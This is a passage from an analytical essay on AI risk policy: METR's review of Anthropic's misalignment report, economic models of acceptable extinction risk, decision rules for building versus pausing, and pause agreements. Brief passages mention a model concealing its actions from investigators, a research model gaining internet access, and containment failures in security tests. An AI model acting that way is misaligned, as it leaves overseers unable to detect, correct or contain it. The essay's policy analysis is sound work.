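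A more capable system might behave better, because it would be quicker to recognise that its surroundings were real. It might also be better at hiding what it had done, which would make a clean inspection less reassuring. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a model is concealing something. If they would detect concealment nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If the model is skilled enough that they would detect concealment only one time in five, finding nothing lowers it to about 8%.

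### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR reviewed the claim in October and agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

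The review supports the view that a catastrophe caused by the misalignment of current models is unlikely, although it does not cover deliberate misuse by people. But limited capability is a reason for confidence that disappears as models improve, and it can disappear quickly. Suppose a catastrophe would require a model to complete ten difficult steps in a row without anyone stopping it. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 99%, about 90% of the time. (Real steps would not be independent, and people would respond to early failures.)

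METR's conclusion may therefore still hold for the next generation of models, but someone would have to test them to find out. It is no reason to expect systems that surpass the best human experts to be safe, because their capabilities would by definition no longer be limited in the same way, but it doesn't show that they would be dangerous either. The evidence from 2026 makes the threat from such systems more than merely conceivable, but it isn't enough to set a useful upper limit on the threat's probability.

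### Scientific disagreement as a legal trigger

Druzin and colleagues argue that disagreement among scientists is itself enough to create a legal duty of precaution. They distinguish three kinds of danger: those that scientists agree exist, those that scientists accept as possible but cannot assign a likelihood to, and those whose existence scientists dispute. They put extinction by AI in the last group. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in natural language processing, for example, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

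Druzin and colleagues start from the Rio Declaration and argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law, applying to public health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to the duty of due diligence, and held that this duty applies even where the scientific evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues combine this duty with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people, and conclude that states must act to reduce the danger of extinction from AI.

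Other authorities are less favourable to the precautionary principle. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that the principle still awaited an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel noted that lawyers were still debating whether it was a principle of general international law. Some courts have treated precaution as a justification for states that choose to regulate, which is much weaker than an obligation to do so.

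The source of a disagreement also matters, because someone with a science degree will dispute almost any claim. Trade rulings let governments rely on a minority opinion if it comes from "qualified and respected" sources. The concern about AI meets that standard, since it is common among people who publish at the field's main conferences. Disagreement of this kind is evidence that a threat is credible, but it does not show how large the threat is or which measures would be proportionate.

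A duty to investigate the danger, share information and cooperate with other states would be modest, and the legal case for it is fairly strong. Druzin and colleagues also want developers to prove their products safe before selling them, and would keep AI products off the market until people fully understand the possible harms. No developer could meet that standard even for the models already in use, so it would amount to a ban. Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from the precautionary approach in a dispute over pulp mills.

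## Whether the gains from advanced AI are small enough to forgo

Rawls's condition on gains is that people care very little about anything above the guaranteed minimum. This is the hardest of his conditions for advanced AI to meet, because a rule that kept AI off the market until people fully understood it would keep out useful products along with dangerous ones, and hardly anyone is indifferent to a cure for cancer. Sunstein objected that removing AI's worst cases would also remove extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

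Researchers have measured some benefits of existing systems. In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues reported full results from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. In September Codreanu and colleagues published a survey of 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. This is weaker evidence, because the savings were self-reported and Google, which sells AI, helped run the study. Gains in national wealth are harder to find. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which was at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years.

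A society that stopped at today's models would keep these benefits but give up whatever more capable systems could add, which nobody can measure yet. Keeping the current benefits makes the guaranteed minimum higher than Sunstein's objection suggests, but people may still care about the further gains. For example, a patient whose disease no current model can help cure has a great deal to gain from a better one.

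### Postponed or lost

Defenders of precaution can reply that a pause only postpones the gains, which is largely right for wealth. Suppose consumption would grow by 10% a year with advanced AI and 2% without it. A one-year delay would leave people about 7% poorer at every later date than without the delay. But in 20 years they would still be more than six times as rich as they are today.

The reply is much weaker for health, because people who die during the delay never receive the cure. Bostrom has based an argument about when to build advanced AI on such deaths. The gains are also postponed rather than lost only if the delay ends. If regulators will not approve a system until its developers meet a standard that nobody knows how to meet, people alive now may lose the gains altogether.

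### What extra wealth is worth

Another defence is that people who are already rich have little use for more money. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out how much difference this makes. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Another year is worth the danger as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

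where δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American, Jones puts v(c) at about 6, since official figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000. The first year of AI therefore has an expected cost of 6% of a year's consumption and a benefit of 10%. As people grow richer, v(c) rises, because they have more to lose and less use for an extra dollar. They should stop when it reaches 10.

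How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ. Doubling people's consumption cuts the value to them of an extra dollar to a half if γ is 1 and to a quarter if γ is 2.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual chance of extinction were 2% instead of 1%, the first year would bring a loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so people should not start at all, whichever value of γ is right. Jones chose both risks only for illustration.

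When γ is 2, utility also cannot exceed 7, however wealthy people become. The formula is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, so utility is 6 today and 6.9 at ten times today's consumption. Someone whose consumption would otherwise stay at today's level should accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction in return for infinite wealth. Jones allows for ordinary growth of 2% a year, which would deliver part of the gain anyway, and this lowers the acceptable risk to about 7%.

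This supports caution, since economists usually take γ to be above 1. But a person who would accept a 7% chance of extinction for more wealth does not care "very little" about that wealth. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is just below that figure, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is far below it. The defence also works better for rich people than for poor ones. With γ at 2 and an annual risk of 1%, someone who starts at half the American average should accept a total risk of about 11%, compared with 4% for someone who starts at the average.

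### Longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk, taken when society adopts AI. It also allows for AI helping people live longer. In the model, 1% of people die each year without AI, so life expectancy is 100 years. In the optimistic case, AI halves the death rate and doubles life expectancy. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
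|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In this model, extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but a second century of life is worth nearly as much as the first. Jones also describes longer life and extinction as "in the same units", because both change people's chances of being alive. When γ is 2, halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of about 26% even if growth stayed at 2%. The argument that rich people have little to gain therefore fails if advanced AI would greatly extend their lives.

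Jones assumes the doubled life expectancy, however, and finding more tumours is a long way from achieving it. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because it also prevents all future generations from existing. When he gives future people more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too.

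That last result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If society could wait, make the technology safer and then adopt it, later generations would get the longer lives without the 90% gamble. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include a pause and, after correcting a code error in 2025, found that some pause is optimal in certain cases. So the postponement defence and the wealth defence are stronger together, though neither helps people who would die during the wait.

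### Does growth make people safer?

Giving up growth could also be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a society whose annual chance of catastrophe depends on its technology and on how much consumption it sacrifices for safety. The chance that it never suffers a catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the risks over all future time. New technology raises the danger at first. But as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. If γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, is above 1, the danger eventually falls fast enough to keep X finite, and the society has some chance of surviving indefinitely.

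In their illustration, the annual risk is 0.1% today, rises for about 25 more years and then declines. The chance of lasting survival is about 65%. If technology jumped ahead ten years, society would skip ten years of risk at slightly over 0.1% a year, and its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. If technology stopped for good, the annual risk would never decline and a catastrophe would certainly happen eventually.

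This is a good argument against halting progress in general, but a much weaker one against slowing the most dangerous AI systems, because the result assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging ways to engineer pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. They also distinguish the danger of living with a technology from the danger of developing it. When the danger comes from development, as in Jones's model of AI, developing faster may leave the total risk unchanged or increase it. Their optimism also depends on governments buying more safety as their citizens grow richer.

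*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates how much spending on safety would be worthwhile. Jones assumes that AI is coming anyway, so people who pay for safety give up other consumption but not the technology. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In his main case, the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1%, half of that risk is avoidable in principle, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. It is then worth spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations.

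The answer can also be zero. In Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile only if

ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ is the fraction of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years available and W is what people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, as a share of a year's GDP. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk of extinction were 0.1%, it would be 0.3, and nothing would be worth spending.

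Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. Jones treated every risk from 0% to 2% as equally likely, again applying the principle of insufficient reason. Widening the range to 10% raised the average to 20.7%. The exact figures are therefore not very reliable, but the case for spending far more than nothing holds over a wide range of assumptions. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

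Even 8% of GDP is a large amount, about twice what the United States lost in economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic. Jones's case for paying it therefore depends on the looser version of the condition on gains, which compares the cost with the possible loss.

### The price of the delays in 2026

If the comparison is what matters, people can ask what they would give up by taking a particular precaution, without deciding whether they care about the gains from AI as a whole. AI companies provided some examples in 2026. OpenAI, for instance, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

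In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced two measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. He opposes a full pause because he thinks it would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

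Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares reportedly rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, citing Reuters). But one morning's trading is weak evidence of how much the delay hurts patients or customers. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had reached a natural gap between training runs, in which case the delay may have forgone almost no benefit.

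It may also have achieved little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how long each measure would delay more capable AI.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
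| 14-day wait after every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait after every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The delay in pretraining has so little effect because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) similarly attribute the modest effect of waiting periods to researchers carrying on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They use the same forecasting model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. Both depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly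 AI will speed up its own development.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If the time gained grew in proportion to the length of each wait, gaining even one year would require waiting nearly six months after every model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

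A precaution can reduce danger even if it barely delays the next model, though. Six weeks of security work, for example, could prevent the theft of a dangerous model. The waiting periods also restrict only one use of a new model. A hospital could use it on the first day, while the company's own researchers could not yet use it to build a successor. Such precautions sacrifice few benefits because they target the danger. A short general delay also sacrifices few benefits, but mainly because it changes little, and lengthening it would postpone the cures along with the dangers.

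Better security, sealed test environments, outside evaluations and short waits before AI is used to improve AI satisfy the condition on gains, because people give up very little for them. Large spending on safety satisfies only the looser version of the condition. A slowdown lasting several years might also satisfy the looser version if it lowered the risk enough and then ended, but it fails the condition as Rawls worded it, because sick and poor people could lose a great deal by waiting. A permanent ban on systems more advanced than today's fails both versions, unless the gains turn out to be much smaller than Sunstein and Amodei expect or the danger much larger than most forecasters expect.

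The precautions that forgo the smallest gains from advanced AI also leave a catastrophe possible. A company with excellent security can still train a system that nobody can control, so the worst outcome is the same with or without that precaution, and maximin gives no reason to take it. Only preventing such systems from existing would remove that outcome, and doing so would mean giving up the gains people care about most.

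## What maximin recommends when building and pausing AI could both be catastrophic

Preventing advanced AI from existing would not make people safe, because a pause has worst cases of its own. If people build it, the worst cases are extinction and a permanent loss of control. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that extinction would then be almost certain, and they call for a worldwide ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a similar proposal, on the grounds that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would threaten everyone wherever someone built it.

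Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Many would be harmful but not catastrophic, such as rules that add paperwork without improving safety. Others are much worse. Development could move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. The apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. A pause meant to be brief could become a permanent ban, and people would never get the benefits of advanced AI. The world would also stay exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI could have reduced.

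*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts rough numbers on that last danger. Its guess is that each year of delay lets researchers cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 from climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural disasters combined. Together these add about 0.002 percentage points of risk a year, roughly 1/500 of the reduction in AI risk from a year's delay. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on the risk from other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, which could let small groups make extremely dangerous pathogens.

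The risk of losing a lead to less careful developers is credible, since the leading companies are only months apart. Totalitarian enforcement is more speculative, because inspecting large data centres does not require a police state. It would become more plausible if people could train dangerous models on home computers, which Bostrom mentions as a possible result of a long pause.

### The tie and how to break it

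If an engineered pandemic or a reckless developer could end humanity during a pause, extinction is the worst outcome of both building AI and pausing it. Plain maximin then gives no reason to prefer either option, even if extinction is far more likely under one of them. Pissarskoi found the same tie when comparing climate policies.

The tie also breaks if someone thinks one option could lead to something worse than extinction. If they think this outcome is AI keeping people in permanent misery, maximin recommends pausing. If they think it is a permanent worldwide tyranny set up to enforce a ban, maximin recommends building. As with the farmer's imaginary fungus, the recommendation depends on which option someone has imagined the worst outcome for.

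To compare other rules, suppose extinction has a value of 0, today's world 60 and a world with safe advanced AI 100 (the figures in this example are invented).

| | Both are safe | Only building is fatal | Only pausing is fatal | Both are fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Pause | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Leximin extends maximin by comparing the next worst outcomes whenever the worst are equal, and so on up the list. Both options have two outcomes of 0, and the next worst is 100 for building and 60 for pausing, so leximin favours building. But splitting the second column into "fatal because the AI is misaligned" and "fatal because people misuse it" reverses the recommendation without changing the danger, because building then has three outcomes of 0 and pausing still has two.

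Minimax regret favours building, because the largest regret is 60 for building and 100 for pausing. The 100 comes from the third column, in which something that advanced AI would have prevented kills people during a pause. If that case is not credible, the largest regret for pausing falls to 40 and the rule favours pausing.

Now suppose forecasters can give ranges for the chance of extinction, 1% to 30% if people build AI and 0.5% to 5% if they pause. Building then has an expected utility of at least 70 and pausing at least 57, so maxmin expected utility favours building. If the upper limit for building were 50% instead, the minimum expected utility of building would fall to 50 and the rule would favour pausing. A more cautious rule would minimise the highest chance of extinction, whatever else is at stake.

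| Rule | Building at most 30% likely to be fatal | Building at most 50% likely to be fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain maximin | Tie | Tie |
| Leximin, with four states | Build | Build |
| Minimax regret, with four states | Build (60 against 100) | Build (60 against 100) |
| Maxmin expected utility | Build (70 against 57) | Pause (57 against 50) |
| Lowest maximum chance of extinction | Pause (5% against 30%) | Pause (5% against 50%) |

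Maxmin expected utility switches from building to pausing when the upper limit on the risk from building passes 43%. The value assigned to today's world matters just as much. If it is 80 instead of 60, pausing has a minimum expected utility of 76 and wins even in the first column. Nobody has a way to measure whether the present is worth 60 or 80 on this scale, and a healthy person in a rich country may well put it higher than someone who is poor or ill. The last rule in the table avoids that question, but someone following it would pause to avoid an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk, even if building would end all disease.

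The table also assumes that a pause never ends. Suppose instead that people pause, with at most a 5% chance of extinction, and then build a system with at most a 15% chance of causing extinction. The minimum is now 0.95 × 0.85 × 100, or about 81, which is better than the 70 for building at once. If people learn nothing during the pause and the upper limit on the risk from building is still 30%, the minimum is 66.5, which is worse. In this example, a pause is worthwhile only if it lowers that limit below about 26%.

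### Stefánsson on trading away safety

Refusing every trade between extinction and ordinary goods seems too strict. Most people accept some of these trades. For example, they support AI research because it promises fewer road deaths and more accurate diagnoses, even though it plausibly makes a catastrophe more likely. But many supporters of precaution would think that maxmin expected utility allows such trades too readily. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves that a position in between is hard to find.

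One compromise is to allow a small increase in the risk of catastrophe if the benefit is large enough, but never a large increase. Suppose a cautious AI policy has a 2% chance of catastrophe, a moderate one 4% and a fast one 6%. A government decides that the benefits of moving faster can justify adding two percentage points of risk, but never four. It then finds the moderate policy at least as good as the cautious one and the fast policy at least as good as the moderate one, yet it prefers the cautious policy to the fast one. These preferences are circular, so a government that sped up one step at a time would end up with a policy it considers worse than the one it started with.

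The other compromise is to ignore catastrophic risks below some threshold. But as Vredenburgh found, each AI system can fall below the threshold while the whole series exceeds it. Stefánsson shows that such conflicts arise even when the systems do not affect each other, so a regulator would have to consider together every system that anyone might ever propose. Vredenburgh adds that the principle may even seem to require building each system, because each has significant benefits and a tiny risk of its own.

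The threshold is easier to accept than the circle. A regulator could set a limit on total risk and subtract each system it approves, much as governments do with carbon budgets. Early applicants might use up the budget before more valuable systems were considered, but the total would stay below the limit. Stefánsson's results require only rough comparisons of likelihood, so they apply even when exact probabilities are unavailable. They would not apply to people who could make no such comparisons, but he thinks hardly anyone is ever in that position.

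### Bostrom's case for surgery

Bostrom is willing to give up a great deal of safety to build superintelligence. He thinks building it is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some critics have made. The patient may die in surgery but will die soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes.

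His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, it might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the extra centuries. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

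That model compares building now with never building. In the next one, safety research lowers the risk each year while people go on dying of other causes. Bostrom gives a formula for the best launch date, and it implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is today's annual death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the speed at which the risk falls. When the risk falls faster, waiting is more worthwhile, so the acceptable risk is lower.

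| Annual fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait, if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 9 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years |

The waits are longest when progress is neither very fast nor very slow. In the second row, people would launch despite an almost one in three chance of extinction. In Bostrom's later models, giving less weight to distant years, or being averse to gambling with one's life, usually lengthens the wait. Giving priority to the worst off shortens it, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

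He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system. There might be weeks or months of very rapid progress, a year or so of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If ageing could be treated effectively without superintelligence, longer waits would be worthwhile because fewer people would die in the meantime.

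The weak point of this plan is its timing, because a late pause helps only if people can safely contain and study the system they have just built. The *International Agreement* proposal calls for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system, because researchers can't reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. The break-ins during Anthropic's 2026 security tests are a reason to worry about containment, which failed there because of a simple misconfiguration.

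### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive now, and only how long and how well they live, not what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after them. Häggström suspects most ordinary people would think it mad to accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone by 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement because that would amount to a ban.

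Other readers pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the chance of extinction can also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the simple model equally justifies killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could have descendants, whereas a 97% chance of extinction would probably leave nobody.

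Bostrom answered that the 97% figure is the point at which life expectancy stops rising, not the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop. His earlier work centred on future generations, and he regards the interests of existing people as one part of a more complex view. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states that its analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that he set aside a companion analysis of how to minimise existential risk and may never write it.

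Häggström anticipated this defence and finds it too convenient. He argues that a writer who publishes the case for haste first is responsible for its effect on people with the power to act on it. Bostrom's answers explain what his models are for, but they also leave the 97% figure with little bearing on policy, because it applies to a choice between building AI now and never building it, made by people who care nothing about what happens after their own deaths.

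Bostrom's surgery comparison is more useful because it shows that a pause has real victims. But a surgery patient consents and risks only their own life, and Bostrom's calculation does not provide for the fair shares and control that Hansson's criterion requires.

### Could safety work make the disaster bigger?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025) that safety research could do harm, although everyone in this dispute assumes that it helps. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would only fall from higher up.

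Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen at some point. (They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Suppose AI would soon cause an accident that kills 20,000 people, and safety work would postpone the first accident until AI could kill 2 million. If an accident is certain, safety work makes it a hundred times deadlier. If safety work might prevent accidents altogether, it would need a 99% chance of doing so to keep expected deaths at 20,000.

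Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could ever become that good. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Near-perfect safety also requires ever finer control, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safeguards kept pace with the danger on average, a brief lapse would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a later lapse would do more harm.

The argument's weakness is that it counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first successful attack is larger, but it is still plainly right, because the other attacks will happen anyway. They reply that with AI the later disasters are not certain, and that an early one might lead people to prevent them. The case against safety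 work then holds only if a small disaster would stop or greatly slow development. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted less than two weeks, which suggests that it might not, but the incident that prompted the pause was far milder than 10,000 deaths and so is weak evidence about how people would react to a real disaster.

Vredenburgh considers a regulator who keeps safety rules loose in the hope that an accident will win support for a ban. This would also be a moral problem, because the regulator would be using the victims merely as a means of protecting others. If the regulator did not intend an accident, only luck could produce one that was bad enough to change policy but not bad enough to end everything.

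Readers who discussed Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne online were divided. One called the argument an excellent point that also applied to his own alignment methods. Another asked whether it assumes its conclusion, and a third pointed out that the main safety measure now under discussion is to halt development. That last objection limits the argument considerably, because a halt keeps the climber where she is instead of helping her go higher, as chalk does. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their view. Their argument is therefore no objection to a pause, but it is a reason to be wary of safety work that mainly lets companies build more powerful systems sooner.

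### Can people undo a pause?

Supporters of a pause often say that people can end it if it proves to be a mistake but can't reverse extinction. This argument from option value depends on whether people remain able to end the pause and learn something while they wait.

In one respect a pause is easier to reverse than it looks. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company whose computing power doubles every six months. If the company starts a year late, it has four times the computing power, so it can repeat its original path of development with an eighth of that power instead of half and use the rest for safety research. A company could therefore spend the first months entirely on safety and then develop its models as originally planned, without the delay growing.

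Gan notes that a pause removes the danger of training a stronger model but not the danger of using the current one. The company learns little during the pause if it gives all its computing power to customers, and if it works on safety instead, how much it gains depends on how productive that work is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, a limit on monthly risk requires safety research to cut the final model's danger by a factor of about 57. That would take at least 17 months with all the company's computing power, and the company can take no more than 30 months in total before a rival catches up. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company could not meet both limits.

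Some losses during a pause are permanent, including the deaths of people waiting for a cure. A developer that lets a rival overtake it may also never recover its lead. Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone choosing that. If each new group of leaders is healthy enough to prefer waiting another decade, each will postpone the launch again. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a single world authority would have no competitors.

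Even so, a pause has the important advantage that a government can still change course if the pause proves to be a mistake, although lives and time will have been lost, whereas nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction. This is a reason to prefer a pause with a review date and a research plan, but it gives little support to an open-ended one.

### One company, one state or all states

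A company can stop only its own work. Suppose, in the earlier example, that if a careful company withdraws, its rivals' systems have up to a 35% chance of ending humanity, compared with up to 30% if it stays. Stopping then has a minimum expected utility of 65, and continuing has 70. Even the rule of minimising the highest chance of extinction favours continuing. But every company can reason this way, and each is likely to consider itself the most careful.

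Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using part of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no enforcement apparatus and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads would not allow much time.

A state can stop all the companies within its borders, but not its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates that a leading country could halt for about 12 months without losing its lead if its nearest rival were six months behind. The rival initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, so it slows down as the gap closes. In Gan's model, a domestic cap on monthly risk makes the leading country's own AI safer but increases the danger to the world, because it slows the leader late in the process and lets the rival catch up when both have very capable systems. Bostrom adds that a national pause with an exemption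 for defence could push the work into military programmes, with less public oversight.

Only an agreement covering all states could eliminate the risk of AI-caused extinction, and only while they all complied. Gan models a pause agreement between two countries. Each must be able to detect and answer a secret violation in time, but computing power keeps growing during the pause. As a result, the time a cheating rival would need to reach the level at which development was paused falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 after two years. In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep to the agreement for about 19 months. Joint, verified safety research extends this to about 26 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. Doubling that cost rules out cooperation from the start. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they depend on assumed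 payoffs and on a scenario in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

They are still hard to reconcile with the *International Agreement* proposal, which warns that even a five-year pause might not be enough. Restricting the supply of chips as well as their use would help, because growth in computing power makes cheating easier over time. But better algorithms could make up for fewer chips, and the proposal concedes that its restrictions would fail if someone found a different way to build AI that needed far less computing power.
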